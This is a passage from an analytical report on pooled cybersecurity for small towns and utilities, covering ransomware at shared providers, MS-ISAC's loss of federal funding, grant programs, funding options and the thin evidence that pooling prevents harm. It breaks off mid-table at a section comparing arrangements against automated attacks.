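Towns that run their own systems also fail, usually with little outside attention. *Cyberattacke Witten* (Hasenberg, 2026) reports that after ransomware hit the German city of Witten, the police decided the city did not count as critical infrastructure, the federal cybersecurity agency said it was not responsible, and the state gave no help. Neighboring towns offered support, and private contractors came at once. By contrast, the same federal agency and several ministries helped Südwestfalen-IT recover. The state has offered emergency help to individual towns since 2025. The *IT-Sicherheitsbericht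 2025* from LVR, a regional authority, also mentions the small municipality of Untereisesheim, where ransomware forced the administration into extensive emergency operation.

If 72 separate towns each have a 5% chance of a serious outage in a given year, an average of 3.6 towns will have one each year. If all 72 move to a provider that also has a 5% chance, the average is still 3.6, but no town has an outage in 19 years out of 20 and all 72 go down in the other. Pooling reduces the number of outages only if the provider is safer than the towns were. If recovery from a joint outage takes three times as long, the provider's chance must be about 1.7% to match the towns' total downtime. As in the common-shock model, when all the towns go down together, no neighbor has a technician to spare.

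A shared provider can afford better security than a small agency could alone. Südwestfalen-IT budgeted a high six-figure sum in euros for security investments in 2025, which is less than €14,000 per member. But a larger provider may also attract more attackers. Schmidt and colleagues cite American research that found a smaller attack surface (the set of points an attacker could try) in rural places with little demand for digital services. They still conclude that small towns have to pool because they lack the money and staff to do otherwise. Their evidence on this is thin, since they interviewed two people, both members of the assembly that governs Südwestfalen-IT.

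Published breach counts cannot establish how often isolated towns fail. Sweden's privacy regulator received 12,276 breach notifications in 2025, nearly 90% more than the year before, and linked the increase to major breaches at service providers, according to GRC Report's *Sweden Reports Record Personal Data Breaches in 2025*. Each customer of a provider files its own notification, and the regulator received about 70 within days of the Miljödata attack. One attack on a shared provider can therefore add dozens of notifications to the count, while an attack on a single town adds one, or none if the town doesn't report it.

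### Safeguards for shared providers

The best evidence is for separating clients from one another. The attackers at Südwestfalen-IT never got beyond the one domain, and the investigators found no sign of them on nearly 900 servers in other parts of the network. Separation may not be the only reason, because the other domains did not have the readable password and the attackers may never have tried to enter them. Separation did not prevent the outage, since staff shut everything down as a precaution, but it did leave cleaner systems from which the investigators proposed to run emergency services. Südwestfalen-IT has since divided its network further.

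With separate credentials, the provider uses a different administrator account for each client, so one stolen password gives access to only one town. Separate accounts only help if they are hard to steal. A second login step on the VPN would probably have stopped the attackers from using guessed passwords. A second step is not enough by itself. Miljödata had one on its internal services, along with separate accounts for different roles, and its attackers got around both by exploiting a flaw in a server.

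Independent backups are copies that an intruder with the provider's passwords cannot delete. Intact backups let Südwestfalen-IT refuse to negotiate with the attackers. The backups may have survived partly by luck, since the attackers did try to read the passwords of a backup system, but on a computer that belonged to one municipality and played no part in the provider's recovery plan. Backups also restore data much faster than they restore services, as the eleven-month recovery shows, and they don't protect against leaks.

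Monitoring belongs on the list as well. Both providers added round-the-clock detection or stronger detection tools after their attacks. Sportadmin, which supplies software to sports clubs, had no system for detecting intrusions in real time. Sweden's regulator concluded that such a system would have left the company better placed to prevent its breach or at least limit it, according to EDPB's *Swedish SA*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. That is a regulator's judgment after the fact, and nobody has compared similar providers with and without monitoring.

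The evidence for exit plans is the weakest. Some of Südwestfalen-IT's members restored services on their own, but there is no public account of how many did or how long it took. The provider itself needed about 170 people and eleven months to recover, so no town could move everything elsewhere in a week. A realistic plan would cover a few services, such as benefit payments, and include a copy of the data that another company's software can read and a paper procedure to use until that software is running. One member city is planning offline fallbacks of this kind.

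Somebody also has to make the provider and its members follow these rules. One official whom Schmidt and colleagues interviewed concluded that "certain things cannot be discussed democratically within such an organisation". Südwestfalen-IT plans to allow only members that meet minimum standards onto its network. Pinske also wants the German government to require local authorities to follow NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, according to heise online's *After cyber attack*. Fines alone are unlikely to ensure compliance. Miljödata's was SEK 1.8 million, less than one krona for each person affected. The Swedish regulator is still examining two municipalities and a region over the same attack, so a town may still be held responsible for data it hands to a provider.

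## Why has the funding been unstable?

Agencies that pool their defense can depend as heavily on a single funder as on a single provider. The federal government paid for MS-ISAC's core work until September 2025, and less than nine months later the center had lost about 70% of its members. The main federal grant program for state and local cybersecurity also expired in September 2025. Dues and state budgets have replaced part of the money, but members and legislatures decide on them a year or so at a time.

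### How MS-ISAC lost its federal money

According to Inside Cybersecurity, New York State launched MS-ISAC in 2003 and paid for it alone, about ten states soon took part, and the first federal agreement came in 2004. Federal money then kept membership free for about 20 years.

Federal funding for MS-ISAC ended in two steps. On March 6, 2025, the government stopped funding ten categories of work, including threat analysis, incident response, training and help for new members, according to the Center for Internet Security's membership FAQ. The National Association of Counties puts the cut at $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget. Federal money for domain blocking, advisories and some of the network sensors continued until CISA's agreement with the nonprofit ended on September 30. In the meantime, the nonprofit paid for the other work itself, and in June it began selling memberships.

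Small agencies pay the least. The Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* lists a maximum price of $1,495 a year for organizations with operating budgets under $25 million, and $29,995 for those with budgets over $1 billion. A small agency that cannot afford the fee can ask for a free first year.

### Who stayed and who left

The funding cut is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition for many agencies at once. Membership went from free to paid for all of them within a few months, and none had chosen the change.

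MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including every state and territory, on the day its federal funding ended. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). These were 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 local bodies with their own memberships, and 2,895 organizations that joined through a statewide membership. The center's newest figure, from November, covers only statewide memberships, which rose from 15 in June to 16.

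States gave different reasons for leaving. Washington cited a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost their membership when it left. Kentucky reviewed its own security programs and concluded that membership was not worth the price. Colorado and Michigan confirmed that they had left, but Cybersecurity Dive reports no reason for either. Connecticut found the money to stay but doubts that it can keep paying, and Virginia has stayed but is negotiating a smaller agreement.

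Only Kentucky's answer is much evidence of what the service is worth. Washington might have stayed at the same price in a better year. Timing also mattered, because the fees came after some states had set their budgets. Mississippi's security chief described that problem in StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), although Mississippi did join.

The fall in membership is also a poor measure of what towns would pay if the alternative were nothing, because many members kept the service after they stopped paying. In June 2026, thousands of localities had neither canceled nor paid, and the center had begun removing them only the month before. An agency that still gets a service free has little reason to buy it. The fall in membership also overstated the loss of protection at that point. The center had a reason to be lenient, since cutting off a county that missed a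 budget deadline could leave it open to attack.

The center has gone further with MS-ISAC Connect, a free program that offers any organization contact with peers, events and access to the center's data, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). Carlos Kizzee said the center could not simply drop more than 18,000 members who had never had to pay. As the theory of free riding predicts, it is hard for the center to charge for warnings that it does not want to withhold from those who don't pay.

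The June count may also make the paid model look stronger than it is. Organizations that signed up before September 1, 2025 got 18 months for the price of 12, so the first of them won't face a renewal bill until late December 2026. Hardship cases get only their first year free, and in June the center had 254 small members on free or discounted terms.

### How a statewide membership covers a town

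Under a statewide membership, the state pays one fee based on its population, and any eligible public body in the state can join at no cost. A town can find out whether its state has paid by signing up on the center's website. If a town buys its own membership and the state pays later, the town can get a refund or credit for the unused part, so it loses little by joining early.

Buying for everyone costs a state $175,000 a year if it has fewer than a million people and $850,000 if it has 15 to 25 million. Small agencies that buy individually pay up to $1,495 each. At that price, $175,000 would cover about 117 agencies and $850,000 about 570. A state that expects more than that to join saves money by buying for everyone, and it doesn't have to ask hundreds of town boards to pay separately.

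The Center for Internet Security says that statewide memberships now cover close to 28,000 organizations, but that figure includes every organization eligible to join. By June, 2,895 of them, about a tenth, had joined this way. The old peak was just over 19,000 enrolled members.

In Texas, more than 6,000 bodies could join under the state's deal and more than 1,500 were already members, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. If all of those members stayed, Texas supplied about half of the national total of 2,895. Its membership ran until November 5, 2026, so the state's renewal decision alone could noticeably change that total.

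As of February, eight states had bought membership for their state agencies only. One was Minnesota, where attackers targeted more than 30 water systems that July. A town utility there would have needed its own membership.

### What happens to a fixed cost when members leave

The nonprofit put the cost of keeping the services going at about $1 million a month. If that cost is fixed at $12 million a year, it works out to about $650 per member with 18,574 members and about $2,140 per member with 5,618.

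This illustration is simplified, since some costs fall when members leave and actual fees depend on each member's budget. The published budget figures also differ because they measure different things.

| Yearly cost | Where the figure comes from | Per member, at 18,574 | Per member, at 5,618 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | What the nonprofit paid to keep services going | $650 | $2,140 |
| $20 million | Twice the $10 million cut, which was about half the budget | $1,080 | $3,560 |
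| $38 million | Total federal contribution in fiscal 2022 | $2,050 | $6,760 |

The $12 million is probably close to the cost of the work that the government canceled in March 2025, since $10 million a year is about $830,000 a month. If so, it is a subsidy and not the whole budget. The $38 million reported in StateTech's *MS-ISAC gets cybersecurity funding boost* (2022) followed an $11 million increase from Congress. It may have paid for work that the later figure leaves out, such as the separate center for election offices, but no public breakdown shows whether it did. The cost per member rises 3.3 times under either budget.

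Small members cannot cover that cost. MS-ISAC had 1,592 members in its lowest price tier in June. If every one paid $1,495, they would raise $2.4 million, a fifth of the $12 million. They raise less than that because some have free or discounted memberships. States, large cities and the nonprofit have to cover the rest. According to the membership FAQ in 2025, fees would rise if federal money fell further. John Gilligan, the nonprofit's head, told Cybersecurity Dive that it still provides some subsidy but would not say for how long.

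The center has cut costs as well as raising money. It reduced its staff and replaced the welcome session for new members with a self-guided website tour. Agencies with no analysts probably needed a person to guide them more than counties with technology departments, which can manage with the tour.

### Was the federal government right to stop?

CISA (2025) described September 30 as the "planned end" of the agreement. It said the change would strengthen accountability and that it would now support states and localities directly through grants, free tools and its own experts. The government also cited overlap with other federal programs. The point about a planned end is fair, because a fixed-term agreement gives no right to renewal, but it does not explain why the government canceled half of the money almost seven months early.

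MS-ISAC's threat data overlapped somewhat with federal data. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* ("CTI" stands for cyber threat intelligence) found that some sources the nonprofit dropped in 2024 contained only stale or second-hand material. Federal sources supplied more than 35% of the data it took in, but on average less than 2% was both unique and shareable. Paying for two bodies looks wasteful if they hold mostly the same data. But according to the same review, most of the intelligence CISA used to send to state and local bodies began with MS-ISAC's data. If so, the government cut funding for the source of much of its own material, and direct support from CISA could not replace it.

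The review concludes that the loss of federal money had a minimal effect on the center's intelligence. It gives these reasons:

- Members bought more network sensors themselves. The center has more than 1,100, and the government had paid for only about 200 of them.
- Endpoint protection, which gives richer data than the sensors, grew by nearly 300,000 computers after mid-2021.
- The sensors detected 18% more incidents in 2025, which the center credits to better detection rules.
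- Staff cuts did harm analysis at first, but automation and fewer requests for help from federal agencies made up for it.

This is the center's assessment of a product it is trying to sell. More detections could also mean more attacks. The timing also favored the center, which had not yet begun removing members who did not pay. By June, the number of sensors, protected computers and users of domain blocking had each dipped slightly. Intelligence may still have held up better than membership, since a small town with no sensor sends the center little data even as a member.

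Critics mostly worry about who no longer receives the intelligence. In August 2025, Robinson, Chase and colleagues (2025), who lead associations of state technology chiefs, counties, mayors, cities and sheriffs, wrote to Congress in support of the center. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources* quotes their warning that losing the services would create "significant vulnerabilities for rural and small communities". Colin Ahern, New York State's director of security and intelligence, expects less visibility and less sharing. These officials also have a stake, since they speak for governments that used to get the services free.

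The critics have a stronger argument about CISA's capacity. CISA promised direct support while the administration was shrinking the agency, which left many state and local officials unsure how much they could rely on it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA replied that it communicates regularly with states and localities and gives them timely intelligence and free tools.

### Bills to restore the money

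In 2025 the National Association of Counties (NACo) asked Congress to put MS-ISAC back into the spending bills for fiscal 2026. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill that would give the center $50 million a year, well above the $38 million of 2022. He also wrote to the homeland security secretary and every governor (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*). In November the center still had no federal money, and Warner's bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

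If federal funding were fully restored, states and towns that now pay would have reason to stop, and the center would again depend on one payer. The FAQ says only that the center would work with its members on how to change prices. The center would be less exposed to the next cut if a smaller federal share covered the smallest public bodies and everyone else paid dues.

### The federal grant program

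Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. States apply for the money and must pass at least 80% of it to local governments, as cash or services. At least a quarter of the total must go to rural areas.

In an average year the local share was about $200 million, or roughly $2,200 for each of the country's 91,438 local governments. In the final round, CISA's *DHS Launches Over $100 Million in Funding to Strengthen Communities’ Cyber Defenses* announced $91.7 million for states, which left about $800 for each local government. Neither amount was enough to hire anyone, so the rule pushed many states toward "whole-of-state" programs that buy one service for many towns, as SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) describes.

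States used the money for hundreds of projects, according to Route Fifty's *States used cyber grants for ‘hundreds’ of key projects, report finds* (2025), which summarizes a GAO audit. Some added a second login step, a safeguard that Sophos often found missing after break-ins. Officials told the auditors they liked FEMA's communication and guidance. But the audit covered what states bought and does not show how many intrusions the purchases prevented.

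GAO found that states could apply before they had worked out their projects, but that the Department of Homeland Security then held the money until they supplied the details. This let slow states into the program but delayed their start. Wisconsin opened applications for fiscal 2024 money on August 17, 2026, almost two years after that fiscal year ended, according to Wisconsin DET's *Cybersecurity Grants*, a page from the state's technology division. Applicants had until October 30, so towns were unlikely to spend any of the money before 2027.

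Delay has one accidental benefit. Because old rounds are still reaching towns, the program's end has not yet hit them in full.

Recipients had to pay part of the cost themselves, and their share rose each year. Congress meant this to gradually reduce their reliance on federal money before the program ended. Under the final round's 40% match, a town needs $4,000 of its own for a $10,000 project. Wisconsin got the match waived for the first three rounds but not the last, so its towns' share jumps from nothing to 40%. One official told GovTech that the changing amounts and match levels were an administrative hassle. Applying is already hard for small agencies because they have few people to write applications.

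State officials told the auditors that they were worried about keeping projects going once the grants ended. Officials from three states stressed the need to renew the program, while others planned to use other grants or their own budgets. A grant suits one-time purchases, such as replacing an old firewall. Monitoring costs the same every year, so a state that starts it with a four-year grant will need another source of money to continue it.

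### Could a grant buy MS-ISAC membership?

For most of the time when agencies had to decide whether to pay for MS-ISAC membership, they could not use federal grant money. In August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security published rules that barred spending the last round of grants on MS-ISAC. Chris Gergen, North Dakota's security chief, had hoped to buy a statewide membership with the money and told StateScoop that the center's services matched the program's goals.

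FEMA narrowed the ban on June 16, 2026. StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services* reports that FEMA's bulletin let grants pay for single services from a membership organization but not for a fee that bundles several, because FEMA could not tell how much of the fee paid for each service. That is a reasonable accounting concern, but the change did little for a town without a membership, since the center sells its extra services only to members. The town could have used a grant for endpoint protection, but it would first have had to pay the membership fee with other money.

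After the bulletin, the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* (2026) said the nonprofit would look for a way around the bundling problem. It seems to have found one, since its later press release, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, announced that states and localities can now use grants for membership as well. By then the program had no new money to give out, so the change helps only states with earlier grants left to spend.

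The June bulletin also dropped the requirement that grant recipients complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review. FEMA said it might require a different assessment later. Until it does, fewer small agencies will probably take part in the review, which supplies much of what is known about their staffing.

### Where the grant program stands in Congress

The program expired in September 2025 and Congress has not renewed it. *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the House advanced a bipartisan renewal, the PILLAR Act, that would run through 2033, but the Senate has not moved it. *The Big Shift*, a magazine feature, notes that the renewal has no stated amount, so even if it passed, Congress would still have to vote the money each year.

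In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year, more than three times the program's final round of funding. Press reports call this roughly the program's yearly average, though $1 billion over four years is $250 million a year. Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November, arguing that federal money helps smaller governments defend against faster, AI-powered attacks, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

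Some states told the auditors they would fall back on the Homeland Security Grant Program, StateScoop reported, but that money is also uncertain. In July 2026, more than 24 states sued over election and immigration conditions that the administration had attached to billions of dollars in disaster and homeland security grants, according to FireRescue1's *Over 24 states sue Trump administration over conditions on disaster funding, grants* (2026). Towns receive their grants through the state but have no say in such a dispute.

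### Other ways to pay

| Source | Who decides | Main strength | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | Each agency, usually every year | Members can leave a poor service | The poorest leave first, and the cost per remaining member rises |
| State budget | Legislature and governor | One decision covers every eligible body | One decision can also drop them all |
| Cost recovery | The provider, within the law | Agencies pay for what they use | Agencies put off asking for help |
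| Insurance pool | The pool's board | The pool saves money when members avoid attacks | One common shock can use up years of premiums |
| Utility rates | A utility's board or a state regulator | Steady, and outside federal and state budgets | Works only for utilities, and is dear for the smallest |

Judging by the June count, state budgets have kept more small bodies in MS-ISAC than their own dues have. But state budgets are also the most likely to cause another sudden loss, as Washington's 500 local bodies found. A multiyear contract would help, but the center offered only annual terms when it introduced the fees.

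**Cost recovery** means charging agencies for the services they use. It works tolerably well for everyday services with a known price. The Center for Internet Security charges $54 to $72 a year to protect and monitor one computer, so a town with 40 computers would pay $2,160 to $2,880, plus up to $1,495 for the required membership. The total is about 4% of a $100,000 security budget, though many towns have no such budget. Charging for emergency help is riskier because victims of ransomware are already slow to report, and a town that expects a bill may wait another day to call. Texas law lets the state's Cyber Command recover costs from local governments. This would do less harm if the command charged for monitoring but not for the first days of an emergency.

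**Insurance pools** let local governments cover one another's losses. Because a pool bears the cost of every member's attack, it has a reason to pay for prevention that a single town lacks. Suppose each of 100 towns has a 2% chance a year of an attack that costs $250,000. The expected loss is $5,000 per town, so a pool that buys each town a $1,495 membership saves money if membership prevents at least 30% of the losses. Nobody has shown that it prevents that much. A pool is also vulnerable to a single event that hits many members at once. If one hit 30 of the 100 towns, the pool would owe $7.5 million, or 15 years of expected losses, and would need reinsurance or a limit on what it pays.

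Insurers already influence these decisions. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they consider whether a local government belongs to an information-sharing center and has outside help for incidents. A town that drops its membership may therefore pay more for coverage or have trouble collecting on a claim. The size of any increase is not public, and a town needs that figure to know whether leaving would save money.

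Utility rates are the steadiest source of funding because customers pay them every month, whatever happens in Congress. The electricity sector's compulsory charges for its own center work in much the same way. Rates are harder to use for small water systems, which have few customers to share the cost. These systems serve fewer than 600 people on average, or perhaps 240 households. A $1,495 membership would cost each household about $6 a year, and a $6,700 share of a monitoring seat would cost about $28. At a utility with 10,000 households, the same share would cost each household 67 cents. The smallest systems would therefore need either a flat charge on every water customer in the state or a subsidy from larger utilities, whose customers might reasonably object to paying for another town's system.

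Utilities can also borrow for equipment. GAO's *Federal Grants* lists the EPA's revolving funds among the programs that can cover cybersecurity costs. States use these funds mainly to make cheap loans to water and wastewater systems. A utility could use a loan to replace a pump controller that no longer gets patches, but it would have to repay the loan from rates and still pay somebody every year to watch the network.

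## How strong is the evidence that pooling reduces harm?

The evidence that pooling reduces harm is weak. Agencies and researchers have recorded the services pools deliver, members' self-assessment scores and the training utilities complete, but they have seldom counted the attacks that a pool prevented or shortened. Two of the most quoted figures, one on the return from a state cyber corps and the other on coaching for water utilities, are also inconsistent with the numbers published alongside them.

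### What the Berkeley values measure

In May 2026 Grace Menna of UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a guidebook that estimates the dollar value of state programs. StateScoop reports that it puts the value of a regional security operations center at $1.1 million to $2.6 million a year and that of a state cyber corps at $1.4 million to $7.5 million. University clinics, where students give local organizations free security help, are worth $12,000 to $150,000, according to Help Net Security's *US states step up cyber defenses to protect local communities*.

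The values appear to measure services delivered rather than losses avoided. Help Net Security calls the corps figure "gross economic value", which normally means value before subtracting the program's costs. One corps that answered Menna's survey estimated its "total service value", including incident response and preventive work. Neither news account explains how the programs priced their services, but the most likely method is to estimate what a private company would have charged.

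The market value of donated services can differ greatly from the harm they prevent. Suppose volunteers spend 200 hours rebuilding a town's network, and a consultant would have charged $250 an hour. The service is worth $50,000 whether or not the town gets its tax records back. If the town could not have hired anyone, the volunteers may have saved it far more than that. If the state would have sent a contractor anyway, they saved the contractor's fee and prevented little harm. A risk assessment that nobody acts on also has the same market price as one that leads a school to fix its logins.

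Gross value is also weak evidence that a program pays for itself. By the earlier estimate, the analysts at Angelo State's center would cost $901,000 to $1.55 million a year in wages alone, not far below the value credited to a whole center. If Texas still has three regional centers, its latest budget request comes to about $5.2 million a year for each, twice the highest estimate of that value, though some of the money is for expansion.

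A state also can't add the values of its programs together. Menna compares a regional center to a smoke alarm and a cyber corps to a volunteer fire department. If the center detects an intruder and the corps removes it, both may take credit for preventing the same harm.

### The 747% return

The main figure is the corps's own estimate of the value of its services. StateScoop reports that an annual budget of $1.15 million led to $20.1 million worth of services over four years, a return of 747%. But four years of that budget comes to $4.6 million, so the net gain is $15.5 million and the return is 337%.

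StateScoop does not print the calculation, but a return of 747% would require a total cost of about $2.4 million. The corps may have started small and reached $1.15 million a year only recently, or someone may have compared four years of service with two years of costs, which would give 774%.

Even 337% would be excellent, but the $20.1 million is hard to account for. It comes to about $5 million a year, or 20,100 hours at $250 an hour. In a corps of 50, each volunteer would have to give about 400 hours a year, or ten weeks of full-time work. The corps, which StateScoop does not name, may be larger, or it may have priced some services by the item, such as a seat in a training course. The costs also leave out the time that volunteers or their employers donate.

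UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity also gave Maryland's legislature a much lower figure three months earlier. It said Wisconsin's volunteers saved victims $1.40 in costs such as response and recovery for every $1 spent on the team, a net return of 40%. This figure is closer to a measure of harm because it counts what victims would otherwise have spent, but it still depends on a guess about what they would have done without the team.

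Menna says openly that the numbers are meant to win over legislators who do not respond to warnings about risk. The Berkeley center also helps lead a national network of volunteer programs, so it has a stake in the result. A legislator could reasonably use the guidebook to compare the prices of public and private programs, but not to predict how many outages the money will prevent.

### Maturity scores

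The largest body of data is the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, in which public bodies rate their own security from 1 to 7. In the 2023 round, 46% of states and 35% of local governments met the benchmark. According to the Center for Internet Security's *2019 NCSR Summary Report* (2021), the benchmark is a score of 5, or "Implementation in Process". So an agency can meet it before its defenses are fully in place.

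StateScoop repeated the comparison in September 2026, but participants answered between October 2023 and February 2024, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2024). The state share is probably based on 48 answers, since the company Springbrook Software reports that 22 of 48 states met the minimum. If five fewer states had met it, the gap would have closed.

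More importantly, the comparison is between states and local governments, not between agencies that pool their defense and agencies that don't. The review attributes part of the gap to states having more money.

A better clue is that agencies' scores rise as they keep taking part. The Center for Internet Security reports that agencies with two or more years of participation scored 23% higher than newcomers, and those with nine straight years scored 41% higher. Returning participants also raised their scores by 4% in a year. Eight such rises would compound to 37%, so steady improvement could account for most of the 41%. But an agency that fills in a long voluntary questionnaire nine years running is probably better managed than one that does it once. Its staff may also have learned which answers score well.

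New participants can also hide progress by lowering the average. Suppose 100 returning agencies raise their average from 4.0 to 4.16, and 14 new ones join with an average of 3.0. The overall average rises only to 4.02, although every returning agency may have improved. Participation grew by 14% in the 2023 round, and the federal grant program required its recipients to take part.

Participants answer anonymously, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR)*, so outsiders cannot check their scores against what happened to them later.

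### Did coaches triple the completion rate?

Between 2023 and 2025 the nonprofit Cyber Readiness Institute offered water utilities a free online course in basic security and a free coach who met regularly with one employee. Sharing a coach among many utilities is a simple form of pooling. Microsoft sponsored the pilot, and its final report, *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, gives completion rates of 76.7% with a coach and 23.3% without. Cybersecurity Dive repeated both figures, and Cleaveland wrote that a coached utility was three times as likely to finish.

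The two percentages, 76.7% and 23.3%, cannot be completion rates if the report's other numbers are right. Of the 72 utilities that began, 12 chose to go without a coach, which leaves 60 with one. If 76.7% of those 60 had finished, that would be 46 utilities, but only 43 finished in total. The percentages are probably the shares of finishers who did and did not have a coach, because they add up to exactly 100 and match 33 and 10 out of 43.

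| | Began | Finished (inferred) | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a coach | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Without a coach | 12 | 10 | 83% |

On this reading, the utilities without coaches did better, but that is no evidence that coaching hurts. If coaching made no difference, chance would produce a gap this wide in the same direction about 6% of the time. The utilities also chose whether to have a coach, and those that declined may have had staff who didn't need one.

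The better evidence for coaching comes from earlier pilots. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report* gives a completion rate of 72% in one pilot with coaches, against 11% and 41% in two without. Each pilot had different participants, and the 30-point gap between the two uncoached pilots shows how much that can matter. But one participant said she finished only because she was accountable to her coach.

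Completion is an unreliable measure anyway. In the first phase, seven utilities stopped after finishing at least 84% of the course. The institute traced the problem to a "Congratulations" lesson placed before the end, which it then moved.

Finishing the course also does not mean that a utility fixes its security problems. When asked what might stop them from acting on the training, 26 respondents named a lack of security staff and 24 a lack of money. None of the 57 surveyed utilities reported a ransomware attack during the pilot, but a group that small could have avoided one by chance. If 2% of utilities suffer an attack each year, 57 utilities with no training would have about a 32% chance of going a full year without one.

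### Members against non-members

Comparing incident rates between members and non-members can be very misleading, because careful towns may be more likely to join. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 towns, half are careful and have a 1% chance of an attack each year, while half are careless and have a 5% chance. If a center that does nothing useful attracts 60% of the careful towns and 10% of the careless ones, its members would have an attack rate of 1.6%, against 3.8% for non-members. The center could then advertise that its members suffer 58% fewer attacks.

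Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing center, reports that its members avoid the "wall of shame", a nickname for the federal list of large health-data breaches. It also calls membership further evidence that a company is investing in protection. That is a good reason to doubt that membership itself keeps companies off the list, since those that join may already be better protected. Researchers call this a selection effect.

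Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same organizations before and after they join. Wattal and colleagues did this in *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, using data on more than 3,000 US hospitals from 2010 to 2015. They compared the change in breaches at hospitals that joined a health information exchange, a network for sharing patient records, with the change at hospitals that had not joined. They also matched similar hospitals and used another statistical method to account for hospitals choosing when to join.

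Joining cut the likelihood of a breach by 35%, according to a summary from Temple University. A co-author's page gives the reduction as 1.7 percentage points, or 43%, which implies that about 4% of hospitals would otherwise have had a breach. The 35% and 43% figures presumably come from different versions of the paper.

The result is encouraging because connecting more computers could easily have made things worse. Hospitals that joined went on to adopt more security software, and the benefit was larger in states with security laws for the exchanges. This fits the idea that members of a network have reason to raise their own defenses. But the exchanges share medical records, not warnings about attackers, and even a small hospital usually has more technical staff than a town. The study therefore supports requiring members of a shared network to meet security standards more than it supports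 paying for alerts.

Insurers may already have better data on towns. They ask whether a town belongs to a cyber defense pool, so they could use their claim files to check whether members cost them less. They could also adjust for a town's size and past claims, but not for how carefully it is run.

### Unreported incidents and missing baselines

Better detection can make a successful pool look like a failure. Suppose 100 unmonitored towns have ten intrusions in a year and notice three. A shared security operations center then starts monitoring them, cuts intrusions to five and detects 90% of those. Recorded intrusions rise from 3 to 4.5, although the real number has halved.

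Published incident figures can reflect changes in monitoring and reporting as well as changes in attacks. The Center for Internet Security's *2022 NCSR* reports a 313% increase in incidents that its endpoint protection service detected over the first eight months of 2023, but the service had also been spreading to many more computers. THE Journal's *CIS Study Finds 82% of K-12 Organizations Experienced Cyber Threat Impacts* (2025) describes a study that combined survey answers, members' comments and the center's own monitoring records. The 82% covers organizations that reported, and a district can't report an intrusion it never notices.

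A program also needs a baseline, the rate of attacks before it began, to show that it is worth the money. Angelo State's center costs $9,000 a year per client, by the low estimate. If a serious attack costs a town $250,000, the center covers its cost if it lowers the chance of an attack by 3.6 percentage points a year. If that chance was 2% to begin with, even preventing every attack would not cover the cost. If it was 10%, the center would need to prevent a little over a third of attacks. This calculation leaves out harm to residents, such as an ambulance arriving late, and preventing that harm may be the best reason to have the center.

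Programs mostly report their activity rather than any reduction in harm. Tennessee's witness told the House Homeland Security Committee that the state had engaged more than 1,500 organizations and ranked first in the country for completing the self-assessment. GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025) did not assess whether the federal grants reduced incidents.

### A study that a state could run

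Staggered enrollment is the most practical study design. A regional center can't take on every agency at once, so some have to wait anyway. The state could pair applicants of similar type and size, toss a coin to decide which of each pair joins now, and enroll the other a year later. During that year, both groups would face the same criminals and new software flaws, and neither would have chosen when to join. The study wouldn't withhold any service that the center could have provided sooner.

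The number of agencies the study needs depends on which outcome it measures. The table gives rough sample sizes for the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one when there is none. The rates are illustrative.

| Outcome over a year | Waiting group | Enrolled group | Agencies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
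| Serious incident | 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| Known weakness still open 30 days after a warning | 30% | 15% | About 120 |

A study of serious incidents could need almost every local government in Texas, while a study of remediation could use 240 agencies. The state can measure remediation the same way in enrolled and waiting agencies, and the Austin center's outside checks could supply the data because they already cover agencies that have not signed up. The state would also have to warn the waiting towns, because it could not leave a pump controller exposed for the sake of an experiment. The study would then test whether monitoring and hands-on help get more weaknesses fixed than a warning alone, the question that matters most to an agency with no staff.

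The design has limits. Towns that share a contractor may be attacked together, so the state should assign them to the same group, which means the study needs more agencies. If members' reports lead to warnings that also protect towns still waiting to join, the study will understate the benefit. It would take several years, or several states, to learn whether faster fixes lead to fewer outages.

MS-ISAC's loss of members makes a cheaper study possible now. Washington's local agencies did not choose to lose their membership, so researchers could compare their insurance claims and exposed equipment before and after the loss with those of similar agencies in states that kept paying. They would need the date each agency's services actually stopped, since many services continued for months after the fees began.

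New programs can include a comparison group from the start. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot with OpenAI in which state and local agencies will use AI to find weaknesses and help fix them. StateScoop's report on the launch doesn't mention a comparison group, but the center could still create one by randomizing the order in which agencies get the tools.

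## Which arrangements could keep pace with automated attacks?

Arrangements that let software act with members' advance permission could probably keep pace with an automated attack, while those that start with a phone call probably could not. Agencies would still need the phone-based arrangements to rebuild afterward. Past incidents give a fair idea of how fast each form of pooling can act and how many members it can help at once, but nobody has shown which form prevents the most harm.

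### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Time to act | Cost of one more member | In a common shock | Authority on a member's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
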